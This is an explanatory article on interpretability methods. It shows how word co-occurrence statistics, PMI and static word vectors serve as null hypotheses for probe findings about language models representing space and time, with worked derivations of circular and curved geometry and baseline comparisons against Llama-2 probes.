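# Co-occurrence statistics as null hypotheses for interpretability findings

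## What a representation claim says, and the simpler explanation it must beat

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside a trained neural network. Much of its work on language models consists of representation claims, which hold that a model's internal activations encode some named property, such as the latitude of a city, the year a person died, the emotion of a character or the truth of a sentence. But language models learn from text, and text has strong regularities in which words appear near each other. If those regularities alone would produce the pattern a researcher found, the pattern is poor evidence for anything more elaborate. Researchers can therefore treat the regularities as a null hypothesis, the simpler explanation that a finding has to beat.

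### Activations and probes

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a fragment of a word. For each token, it looks up a stored list of numbers called the token's embedding. The list then passes through a series of layers, each of which adjusts the numbers based on the tokens that came before. The list of numbers for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. The smallest version of Meta's Llama-2 has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 entries, none of them labeled.

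A probe is a simple model that predicts a property from a language model's activations. Researchers fit it separately, after the language model is trained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, counts probes among the most widely used tools in mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer networks.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that activations had only three entries, and that the activation at the name "Oslo" were (2, −1, 0.5). A linear probe multiplies each entry by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. With weights of 10, −20 and 10 and a constant of 15, the probe predicts a latitude of 20 + 20 + 5 + 15 = 60 degrees north, which is almost exactly right. If the activation at "Nairobi" were (−1, 0.5, 1), the same weights would give −10 − 10 + 10 + 15 = 5 degrees north. Nairobi lies just over one degree south, so the probe is off by about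 six degrees. Nobody picks the weights by hand. A fitting procedure finds the ones that make the squared errors smallest over a training set of cities, and the researcher then scores the probe on cities outside that set. The usual score is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean).

A perfect probe scores 1. A probe that does no better than always guessing the average latitude scores 0, and a worse one can score below 0 on new cities.

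Real probes work the same way with more numbers. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2 models and saved the activation at the last token of each name, since most names span several tokens and only at the last one has the model processed the whole name. They then fitted weights for latitude and longitude. With thousands of weights a probe can memorise its training examples, so they used ridge regression, which penalises large weights. It chooses the weights W that minimise

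‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²,

where A holds the activations, one row per place, Y holds the true coordinates, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

*Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a model has already seen a benchmark, notes in its review of probing that a sufficiently flexible probe can recover any property computable from the input. High accuracy from such a probe may reflect the probe's own computation more than the network's, which is why researchers keep probes simple. A failed linear probe shows only that the property was not linearly readable at the layer and token the researcher chose.

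A successful probe establishes less than the word "represents" suggests. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that their probes show latitude can be read from the activations, which does not imply that the model uses it. They also describe how the probe itself could supply the map. Suppose the model had only a yes-or-no feature for each country. A probe could give each country's feature a weight equal to that country's latitude, and would then put every city at the centre of its country. The predictions would look like a map, but the geometry would come from the probe's weights, and the model would encode only which country each city is in.

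### Superficial statistics or a model of the world

The current dispute goes back to the abstract of that paper, where Gurnee and Tegmark wrote that language models might learn either "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or "more coherent and grounded representations that reflect the real world". They reported evidence for the second, including probes that predicted the coordinates of places worldwide with an R² of about 0.9. They described maps and timelines as basic ingredients of a world model, but said that such representations do not amount to a dynamic causal model by themselves.

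Kenneth Li had already drawn this contrast earlier in 2023, in the title of an essay for The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* Li uses "surface statistics" to mean a long list of correlations that do not reflect a causal model of the process that generates the text. In Li's parable, a crow outside a window hears two people calling out their moves in the board game Othello, and after many games it starts calling legal moves of its own. It may only have learned which calls tend to follow which. But suppose one of the players finds birdseed on the sill, laid out like the current position, and rearranging the seeds changes the crow's next call to one that is legal only on the rearranged board. Then it is fair to conclude that the crow keeps track of the game.

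The contrast is hard to apply to a real language model because "superficial statistics" doesn't refer to a specific quantity. Researchers can show that a finding beats the statistical explanation only after they specify which statistics they mean, usually co-occurrence, and work out how much those statistics predict.

### Co-occurrence, PMI and static word vectors

Two words co-occur when they appear near each other. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses a window of four words on either side as an example. In its Wikipedia counts, "pie" appears 442 times near "cherry" and 5 times near "digital", while "computer" appears 2 times near "cherry" and 1,670 times near "digital". Each word gets a row of counts, and words with related meanings get similar rows.

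Raw counts favour common words, since "the" appears near everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words appear together with how often they would do so if they were independent:

PMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ].

In an invented corpus of one million short windows of text, "Oslo" appears in 1,000 windows and "fjord" in 2,000. If the two words were unrelated, we would expect them to share 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.002 = 2 windows by chance. They actually share 64, so the ratio is 64 / 2 = 32, and the PMI, its base-2 logarithm, is 5. "The" appears in 900,000 windows and shares 900 of them with "Oslo". That count is much larger than 64, but it is exactly the number expected by chance, so the PMI is 0. "Camel" appears in 4,000 windows and shares only one with "Oslo", where four would be expected, so the PMI is −2. PMI is known to be unreliable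 for rare words. Two words that each occur in only one window, and happen to share it, get a PMI of about 20 from a single coincidence.

The idea that such counts carry meaning comes from 1950s linguistics. In 1957 the linguist J. R. Firth wrote that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with "ongchoi", a Cantonese loanword that few English readers know. A reader who sees the word in sentences about sautéing ongchoi with garlic, serving it over rice, and eating its leaves in salty sauces will guess that it is a leafy green, because "spinach" and "chard" appear in similar contexts.

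A full row of co-occurrence counts has an entry for every word in the vocabulary, usually tens of thousands, and most entries are zero. A static word vector compresses the same information into a few hundred numbers. GloVe fits vectors to a table of co-occurrence counts, word2vec trains vectors to predict neighbouring words, and fastText extends word2vec with fragments of words. All three give a word the same vector in every sentence. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) gives the example of "sharp", which has the same vector in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit". After the embedding layer, a language model's activation at "sharp" depends on the words before it. To represent a multi-word name or a sentence with static vectors, researchers typically average the vectors of its words, which discards word order.

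Co-occurrence statistics can carry information about latitude because, as Barenholtz observes, places in the same region tend to share vocabulary about language, culture and weather. In the invented corpus, Bergen and Tromsø would presumably also have a high PMI with "fjord", and a probe that put a positive weight on the part of the vector reflecting that association would place both towns in the north. It would do the same for a Norwegian town that was not in its training data, with no map involved. Barenholtz therefore treats static vectors as a concrete version of the "superficial statistics" side of Gurnee and Tegmark's contrast. They are a weak version, since a language model learns from far more text and tracks how words relate in context. Their performance is thus a lower bound on what word associations can support, and a model that beats them may still be relying on richer associations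 of the same kind.

### What a null hypothesis is here

In a drug trial, the null hypothesis is that the drug does nothing, and the placebo group shows what the results look like when that is true. Similarly, interpretability researchers build a model or dataset that lacks the mechanism they are claiming, run the same analysis on it, and compare the results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes such a null model as one that keeps a network's architectural properties but disrupts the computation under study. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found apparently meaningful brain activity using the standard analysis of the time. The same thing can happen with networks. If an analysis finds "sentiment" even in a network with random weights, finding it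 in a trained network is not informative on its own.

The comparison is necessary because a probe score has no fixed meaning, as Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?*. An R² of 0.6 is substantial if simple features of the input predict nothing, but it shows nothing new if those features already reach 0.6. Garg uses "floor" for the score achievable from a declared set of simple inputs.

Four nulls matter most for representation claims.

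| Null | What it keeps | What it destroys | The question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The activations, the probe and the set of label values | The match between each item and its own label | Could the probe reach this score by fitting noise? |
| Random network | The architecture, the input text and the labels | Whatever training put into the randomised weights | Did training produce the structure, or do the input and the architecture suffice? |
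| Static word vectors | Each word's average associations across a corpus | Context, word order and all computation by the network | How much of the score do fixed word associations already supply? |
| Edited corpus | The architecture, the training procedure and the rest of the text | One chosen pattern in the training text | Does the structure depend on that pattern? |

With the first three nulls, the finding has to score higher than the null by more than chance variation would allow, which a significance test can check. With an edited corpus, the researcher instead changes the text, trains a new model on it and repeats the analysis. If the structure disappears or changes in step with the edit, the pattern in the text was at least partly responsible for it. If the structure stays the same, the model must have learned it some other way. Because it requires retraining, this null takes the most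 computing, while shuffling labels takes almost none.

The second row covers more than one experiment. A researcher can randomise every weight in the network, or keep the trained token embeddings and randomise only the layers above them. The partial version measures what the layers contribute beyond the embeddings, which are fixed vectors, one per token, shaped by training on text. A probe on the trained network can therefore beat a probe on a fully random network by a wide margin mostly because of the embeddings.

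*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that "different nulls answer different questions", and a finding can pass one and fail another. Shuffled labels are the easiest null to beat. Static vectors of place names would beat them, because those vectors carry information about where places are. Beating shuffled labels therefore doesn't help distinguish word associations from a model of the world. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests its probes against shuffled labels to check that the scores depend on the true pairing of label and activation. It uses a separate classifier on weighted word counts to measure what the wording of each scenario reveals about its label.

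Garg reports a case where the gap between two such tests is very wide. In 2024, Chen and colleagues published probes that predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2's chat version. Their accuracies, 0.94 to 0.98, were high compared with chance. But a classifier given only short word sequences from the conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98, and every published score lay within its margin of error. The conversations were role-played, with the attribute deliberately written into them, so the text revealed the attribute and left the probes almost no room to outperform the classifier. The result therefore doesn't rule out that the model represents its users.

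Conversely, a finding can beat word associations without showing that the model has learned anything. Averaged word vectors contain no information about word order, so a probe for which of two names came first in a sentence could easily outscore them. But an untrained network might match that probe, because the architecture passes along each token's position even without training. An edited corpus can also overturn a result that held up against static vectors, since the researcher may remove a pattern that averaged vectors never recorded, such as a fixed phrase or the usual order of a list.

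## How word counts alone produce circles, curves and maps

Inside language models, the months of the year lie on a circle and years of history lie along a curve, while linear probes can recover latitude and longitude from the activations at place names. Word vectors trained only on pairwise co-occurrence counts form the same shapes, so the shapes don't show by themselves that the models have learned how calendars and maps work. Researchers can derive the shapes mathematically for these vectors, so the co-occurrence null hypothesis predicts the specific geometry to expect if a model has learned only which words appear together.

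### What word2vec computes

The derivation starts with *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014), which works out what the standard version of word2vec is fitting. The algorithm gives each word two vectors, one for when it is at the centre of a window of text and one for when it is a neighbour. Whenever two words appear together in the corpus, training raises the dot product of the centre word's vector and the neighbour's vector (the sum of the products of their matching entries). For each real pair, training also draws k neighbours at random and lowers the centre word's dot product with each of them.

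Take a single pair of words and write x for its dot product, N for the number of times the pair appears together, and E for the number expected by chance. The part of the training objective that involves this pair is

N log σ(x) + kE log σ(−x), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The N term pushes x up and the kE term pushes it down. They balance where the derivative is zero, which happens when e^x = N / (kE). Taking logarithms gives

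x = log(N / E) − log k = PMI − log k.

For "Oslo" and "fjord" in the invented corpus above, N / E is 32. Word2vec uses natural logarithms rather than base 2, so the pair's PMI is about 3.47 instead of 5. The training target is that value when k = 1 and about 1.86 when k = 5. So although word2vec never builds a table of PMI values, its vectors are a compressed version of one.

This solution is exact only if the vectors are long enough for every dot product to reach its own best value. A vocabulary of 25,000 words has 625 million ordered pairs, but each word has only a few hundred numbers, so training can only approximate these values. Levy and Goldberg showed that the approximation gives more weight to frequent pairs, but they did not determine which compressed table results.

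### The matrix M* and its eigenvectors

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answered that question for a close approximation of word2vec. They used one vector per word and replaced the logarithms in the objective with quadratic approximations that are accurate when x is small. The loss for words i and j then becomes, up to constants,

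P(i,j)(x²/4 − x) + P(i)P(j)(x²/4 + x).

Setting its derivative to zero gives the best value of x, which they call M*:

M*(i,j) = (P(i,j) − P(i)P(j)) / (½(P(i,j) + P(i)P(j))).

The numerator is the pair's actual probability minus the probability expected by chance, and the denominator is the average of the two. When a pair occurs about as often as chance predicts, M* is almost equal to PMI. The two measures differ for pairs far from chance, because M* stays between −2 and 2.

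| Pair in the invented corpus | Actual count / chance count | PMI (natural log) | M* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo, the | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oslo, camel | 1/4 | −1.39 | −1.20 |
| Oslo, fjord | 32 | 3.47 | 1.88 |
| Any pair that never co-occurs | 0 | −∞ | −2 |

The bounds matter in practice because a least-squares fit to the PMI table is dominated by pairs that rarely or never co-occur, where PMI tends towards minus infinity. The resulting vectors do poorly on analogies.

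If every pair gets equal weight, the total loss is proportional to ‖WWᵀ − M*‖², where each row of W is one word's vector. An eigenvector of M* is a list of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by M* only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For vectors with d entries, using the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of W, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, minimizes this loss. Each word's vector consists of its entries in those d scaled lists.

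The analysis also describes how the vectors learn these directions one at a time during training, starting with the one with the largest eigenvalue. On two billion tokens of Wikipedia, the simplified method and word2vec learned similar features and scored similarly on benchmarks. The equal weighting limits the analysis, though, because nobody has a formula for the solution with arbitrary weights, and computing it is NP-hard.

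### Four seasons by hand

A small invented table shows how this recipe produces a circle. Suppose neighbouring seasons co-occur three times as often as chance predicts, so their M* is 1, and opposite seasons co-occur exactly as often as chance predicts, so their M* is 0. Each season has the maximum value of 2 with itself.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
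| Spring | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Autumn | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front. Multiplying the table by (1, 1, 1, 1) gives (4, 4, 4, 4), so (1, 1, 1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 4. Multiplying by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (2, 0, −2, 0), and multiplying by (0, 1, 0, −1) gives (0, 2, 0, −2), so both are eigenvectors with eigenvalue 2. The last eigenvector, (1, −1, 1, −1), gives all zeros, so its eigenvalue is 0.

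The eigenvector with eigenvalue 4 adds the same number to every season's vector. Researchers usually centre vectors before plotting them, by subtracting the average, and that removes this eigenvector altogether. The two with eigenvalue 2 remain. Scaled to length one, they are (1, 0, −1, 0)/√2 and (0, 1, 0, −1)/√2, and multiplying by the square root of the eigenvalue cancels the √2. Reading down the two lists gives each season's coordinates:

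winter (1, 0), spring (0, 1), summer (−1, 0), autumn (0, −1).

The seasons sit on a circle in calendar order, although the table's only information about the calendar is that neighbouring seasons co-occur more than opposite ones. If every pair of different seasons had an M* of 1 instead, the eigenvalues would be 5, 1, 1 and 1, and the centred vectors would form the corners of a regular tetrahedron, with all four seasons equally far apart and in no particular order.

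### Translation symmetry and the circle of months

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) generalised this pattern in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They assume translation symmetry, meaning that how much more or less often than chance two words co-occur depends only on the distance between them. January and March would then have the same M* as June and August, since both pairs are two months apart. The distance between months wraps around, so December is one step from January.

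The assumption determines the eigenvectors. Moving every month forward by one step leaves the table unchanged. A wave that rises and falls a whole number of times per year also keeps its form under that move, apart from a shift in where its peaks fall. Multiplying the table by such a wave returns the same wave, stretched by some factor, which makes the wave an eigenvector. Waves come in pairs, a cosine and a sine of the same frequency, and both members have the same eigenvalue. The pair that completes one cycle per year puts month number m at

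(cos(30° × m), sin(30° × m)),

which is a circle with the months 30 degrees apart.

The eigenvalues depend on how co-occurrence falls off with distance. In Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that the fall-off for months is roughly exponential. If the year has length 2 and σ is the distance over which the excess shrinks by a factor of e, then with many evenly spaced words the wave with n cycles per year has the amplitude

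√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)).

Slow waves therefore have the largest amplitudes. With σ equal to half a year, the two-cycle wave has a little over half the amplitude of the one-cycle wave. A plot of the two strongest components shows a circle, and adding a third bends the circle into a saddle, which researchers call the "Pringle".

Vectors built from 2.72 billion tokens of Wikipedia have this form. When Karkada and colleagues treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, all 365 dates traced the predicted curves. The months still form a circle when all month–month co-occurrences are deleted, because other seasonal words such as "ski" carry the same pattern. The mathematics assumes, for simplicity, that M* has no negative eigenvalues, but in Wikipedia about half are negative. The theory correctly predicts the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves, but usually gets their absolute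 size wrong.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, later reached the same prediction through group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, and measured how well it fits a much smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million tokens. They replaced each month pair's M* with the average over all pairs the same distance apart. These averages explained the individual values with an R² of 0.87, so the symmetry in the text is strong but not perfect. They then compared each month's measured position with its predicted one, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The average was 0.96, against 0.35 when they shuffled the month labels. The shuffled score is well above zero because the comparison first rotates the measured points to fit the prediction, and with only twelve points a rotation can produce a partial match by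 chance.

### Years and the open curve

Years don't wrap around from 2020 to 1700, so the waves have to fit on a line with two ends. Karkada and colleagues solved this case for exponential fall-off. The eigenvectors are still sines and cosines, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles. The strongest completes between half a cycle and one cycle over the period, so it broadly runs from low in the early years to high in the late ones. The next completes between one cycle and one and a half, with the middle years at one extreme and years towards both ends at the other. The two form an open, horseshoe-like arc when plotted against each other. Weaker, faster waves add the "ripples" that other researchers had reported in language models' representations of years and numbers.

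The Wikipedia vectors for 1700 to 2020 follow these curves, with kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has unusually many articles about those years, so how often they co-occur with other years depends on more than the distance between the dates. The kinks are good evidence that the co-occurrence counts produce the shape, because the curve is distorted where the symmetry in the text breaks down.

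### Why a linear probe can read the coordinates

If each component is a wave, it may seem odd that a linear probe can recover a plain number such as a year. It can because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. For a coordinate x that runs from −1 to 1,

x = (2/π) × (sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …).

The wave with n cycles explains 6/(π²n²) of the variance in x, which is 61% for the first wave, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. The first five sine waves together give an R² of 0.89. They are among the first ten components, because each sine is paired with a cosine, to which the probe can give zero weight. Using twenty components raises R² to 0.94, which roughly halves the unexplained variance.

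Karkada and colleagues proved the general version for evenly spaced words under periodic symmetry, if slower waves have larger eigenvalues. For large r, the best linear probe's squared error, as a share of the variance, falls at least as fast as r^(−1/D), where r is the number of components and D is the dimension of the coordinate space. Halving this bound takes twice as many components on a timeline (D = 1) and four times as many on a map (D = 2).

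They checked the rate on Wikipedia vectors for 1900 to 2020, training probes on 60 randomly chosen years and testing them on the rest. The training error fell as predicted. The test error rose sharply when the number of components reached 60, the number of training years, but a ridge penalty like Gurnee and Tegmark's prevents this.

Given this result, co-occurrence counts that depend on distance are enough to explain a high R² for latitude in Gurnee and Tegmark's probes. The probes also needed only a modest number of components, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

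### Maps of the United States and of the sky

Real places are not evenly spaced, so there is no simple formula for their eigenvectors. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues built an artificial table in which co-occurrence depends only on the distance between the centres of two states, and computed its eigenvectors numerically. The strongest eigenvectors vary slowly across the map. The strongest components of Wikipedia word vectors look similar, especially when the vectors are low-dimensional. This test is looser than the one for months, because the researchers chose the table's two parameters by eye and report a qualitative match.

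Berdnikov and Liokumovich reported that language models place stars and other celestial objects on a sphere, and asked whether word statistics could explain this. According to Storan and colleagues, if co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the eigenvectors are spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on the surface of a ball. They reanalysed the activations and found the expected groups of spherical harmonics in five of seven models. They also built word vectors from four old astronomy books totalling 131,000 tokens. The average cosine similarity between an object's position in those vectors and its true position was 0.55, which is modest but within the range they expected for such a small sample.

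The same mathematics also works for music. In Bach's 371 chorales, the co-occurrence of major and minor chords stays nearly the same when the music is shifted to another key or turned upside down. Storan and colleagues used that symmetry to predict the geometry of chord vectors, and their prediction had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the measured vectors.

### Analogies from discrete attributes

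Seasons, years and places lie on a continuum, but many words differ in discrete ways, such as male or female and royal or common, and their co-occurrence counts produce a different shape. The best-known example is the analogy king − man + woman ≈ queen, which holds approximately for word2vec vectors. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) derives such analogies by assuming that each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes and that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others.

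Independent effects multiply in the probabilities, so they add in the PMI. Suppose that sharing the same royal status adds 1 to a pair's PMI and differing subtracts 1, while sharing a gender adds 0.25 and differing subtracts 0.25. Apart from a constant that is the same for every pair, these vectors reproduce the whole table:

king (1, 0.5), queen (1, −0.5), man (−1, 0.5), woman (−1, −0.5).

The dot product of "king" and "queen" is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, as it should be, and king − man + woman is (1 + 1 − 1, 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5) = (1, −0.5), which is "queen". In this model the analogy is exact whatever the strength of each attribute. If the vectors come from the plain ratio P(i,j)/(P(i)P(j)) instead of its logarithm, the analogies hold only under narrower conditions. In a test on 19,544 standard analogies with Wikipedia counts, the logarithm gave higher accuracy than the plain ratio.

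The model also explains an earlier finding that such analogies persist after researchers remove every sentence containing both members of a pair like "king" and "queen". With eight attributes, there are 256 possible words and 65,536 entries in the table, only 256 of which are for pairs of words that differ in gender alone. Erasing those entries barely affects the main eigenvectors, because "king" and "queen" still differ in how often they appear near every other gendered word. When Korchinski and colleagues erased the corresponding entries from the Wikipedia table, accuracy dropped only slightly.

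Real attributes are not all binary or fully independent, and the several meanings of a word like "bank" share one row of counts. Some attributes are also nested, such as "dog" within "animal", but *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces the resulting tree-shaped geometry to M* as well.

### From word vectors to language models

All the proofs concern word embedding models, which learn only from pairwise counts. A language model learns to predict the next token from everything before it, and no one has proved that its activations must follow the eigenvectors of M*. Karkada and colleagues expect a resemblance because earlier studies found that language models learn pairwise correlations before more complex ones, and their evidence for it is empirical.

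They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and "In the year 1776", and recorded the activation at the last token. The months formed a circle and the years formed an open, rippled curve, much as in the theory and in the Wikipedia vectors. For US states, they found similar slow variation across the map in both Gemma and EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns whole sentences into vectors. They show the match mainly in side-by-side plots.

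The plots also contain structure that the theory doesn't predict, some of which comes from how Gemma splits text into tokens. Its tokenizer splits years into single digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have unusually similar activations. For the states, the strongest component separated two-token names, such as "New York", from one-token names, and the researchers left that component out of the comparison.

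Word counts predict where the words land, but not the curve that researchers draw between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, examined the gaps in the circle of weekdays, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved an early-layer activation steadily around the circle, the model's output changed little near each day and then switched quickly to the next. Mentioning a clock time moved a weekday's activation by at most 6.3 degrees, although neighbouring days are at least 44 degrees apart. Pushing the activation towards the next day hardly changed the hour the model predicted for an event. In tens of thousands of excerpts from web text, the activations clustered at the seven days and left the gaps empty. The model seems to have seven separate states arranged in a circle, which is all one would expect from seven rows of counts.

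The word "May" is the clearest case of a language model going beyond fixed counts. In a lower-cased corpus, the month shares its row of counts with the verb in "it may rain", so its static vector lies off the circle, and Karkada and colleagues had to leave it out when computing the components for the word vectors. In Gemma, "May" is also out of place through all of the layers when the prompt is only the name of the month. When the prompt begins with "The month of the year is", the displacement fades from layer to layer and the circle becomes more regular. The theory gives each word a single position, so it cannot describe this correction, and Karkada and colleagues leave its explanation to future work.

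## Static word vectors as a baseline for places and dates

Word co-occurrence counts that fall off with distance can produce a map. To estimate how much of a particular probe's score they account for, researchers can fit the same probe to static word vectors for the same names and compare the scores. Versions of this comparison go back to 2009. The most thorough one reuses the places and historical figures from Gurnee and Tegmark's paper. In it, the probe scores higher on the language model, but mostly because the model's vectors better separate places by country and people by the century they died in.

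### From fifty cities to forty thousand places

In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) tested whether the relative locations of 50 large US cities could be recovered from newspaper text. They took three to five million words from each of three newspapers and used latent semantic analysis, a forerunner of word2vec, to compress a table of which words appear in which paragraphs into a 300-number vector for each word. A scaling algorithm then placed cities with similar vectors close together on a plane. The algorithm had no access to coordinates, but its layouts correlated with the real map at 0.53 for the Wall Street Journal, 0.43 for the Los Angeles Times and 0.28 for the New York Times.

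In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) compared word2vec with language models of the time on 3,527 cities around the world. They scored each model by the fraction by which a probe reduced its average error in kilometres, relative to the same probe trained on shuffled coordinates. With a linear probe, word2vec scored 0.50. Only the larger version of Google's BERT did better, at 0.56, while OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 0.36. With a small neural network as the probe, word2vec scored highest. All the models were off by thousands of kilometres on average, and the paper concluded that the models had learned only limited geography.

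Gurnee and Tegmark knew of this work. They objected that the earlier word-vector studies covered a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations, and that the largest model Liétard and colleagues tested was far smaller than Llama-2. Their own data covered much more. The 39,585 places include cities, lakes and buildings, each with a Wikipedia article that had at least 5,000 views in three years. The 37,539 historical figures are the most famous people to have died in each decade from 1000 BC to AD 2000, up to 350 per decade. Linear probes on Llama-2 gave these R² values on held-out items:

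| Property | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place coordinates | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Year of death | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |

Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network changed these scores by at most 0.02. Scores were lower on finer maps, with the 70B model reaching only 0.36 for places within New York City.

In *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, a newsletter post about the paper, the researcher Sebastian Ruder called the result unsurprising given what older models could do and argued that such studies should use those models as baselines.

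### The comparison on the same items

Barenholtz ran that baseline on both datasets. Each row of a matrix S is the average of one name's word vectors, and S replaces the activations A in the ridge regression. The type of probe, training names, test names and R² formula stay the same.

A name needs at least one word with a vector, which holds for 85% to 92% of the places and 97% or 98% of the figures, depending on the vectors. The scores were:

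| Static vectors, averaged over the name | Place coordinates (R²) | Year of death (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| word2vec | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| fastText | 0.59 | 0.57 |

Barenholtz also re-extracted activations from Llama-2-7B and got 0.87 and 0.78, almost exactly the published values. Pythia-2.8B, a smaller model trained on 300 billion tokens instead of Llama-2's two trillion, scored 0.74 and 0.70. Static vectors explain about half of the variance, clearly less than the language models do. Llama-2 scores 0.28 to 0.41 higher than GloVe on the same test items, and the 95% confidence intervals for the difference exclude zero. Barenholtz computed those intervals by resampling whole countries or centuries, since two towns in the same country are not independent evidence.

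The lead could have had a trivial cause. Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers per activation and the static vectors have 300, so its probe has more to work with. But cutting the activations down to their 300 strongest components lowered the scores by only about 0.02. Another possibility is that Llama-2 is simply combining the pieces of long names. Averaging its own input embeddings over all the tokens of a name gave 0.53 for latitude, 0.60 for longitude and 0.52 for year of death, which is roughly what static vectors achieve. Most of the lead must then come from what the layers do with those embeddings. (Other researchers have run the same places through partly random networks, which tests the layers' contribution more directly.)

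Barenholtz correlated each common word's similarity to the place names with the places' coordinates, to see what a probe could be using in the static vectors. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of western places were closer to "ucla" and "purdue". Southern names were closer to "mozambican" and "dengue". The northern words included "theorem" and "xerox", which Barenholtz doesn't try to interpret. The strongest correlations reached 0.45, although none of these words refers to a coordinate. Country names matter more than most other categories. Removing the 20 directions they span lowered R² for latitude by 0.095, compared with 0.032 for matched sets of random words. The baseline R² was 0.47, so most of the signal remained, spread over the rest of the vocabulary.

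### Vectors for entities instead of words

Ambiguous place names are a handicap for averaged word vectors. The Swiss town of Fully, for example, has the same static vector as the English adverb "fully". *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) uses the town as an example of how the same ambiguity makes counting place names in a corpus unreliable.

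*Wikipedia2Vec* (2018) describes a tool that avoids the problem by giving each Wikipedia article its own static vector. The tool uses hyperlinks to identify which entity a phrase refers to. It trains an entity's vector to predict the words around links to that entity's article, much as word2vec predicts neighbouring words. It can also train the vector to predict which other articles are linked to that one. The town of Fully then has a vector learned from text about the town.

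Barenholtz tested these vectors on the items that have one. R² and the within-country correlation appear as latitude / longitude.

| Representation | Places: R² | Places: within-country r | Places: median error | Figures: R² | Figures: median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
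| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The entity vectors' R² matches Pythia's on places and is statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2's on year of death. Their R² on places is 0.11 lower than Llama-2's.

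Pythia and the entity vectors have the same R² for places, but Pythia's median error is half as large. R² squares the errors, so placing a few names on the wrong continent can lower it as much as a moderate error on every name. Pythia probably gets most places roughly right and some badly wrong, while the entity vectors put nearly every place somewhat off. Llama-2's advantage over the entity vectors is also much larger by median error than by R². Its median error is 758 km, less than a third of their 2,448 km.

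### What knowing only the country is worth

Barenholtz constructed an oracle, a hypothetical predictor that is given part of the answer. Its only input is each place's true country, and it always predicts the average coordinates of that country's places in the training set. It scores 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the language models.

Knowing only a place's country is enough to predict its location well, because countries are small compared with the world. Bergen, Oslo and Tromsø lie at about 60, 60 and 70 degrees north. Predicting their average, 63 degrees, for all three gives errors of about 3, 3 and 7 degrees, which are small in a dataset where places can be 100 degrees apart. The effect is even stronger for dates. Predicting a person's year of death from the correct century alone gives an R² of 1.00 after rounding. If deaths are spread evenly over a century,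 their standard deviation is about 29 years, compared with more than 400 years for the whole dataset, so the century leaves less than 1% of the variance unexplained.

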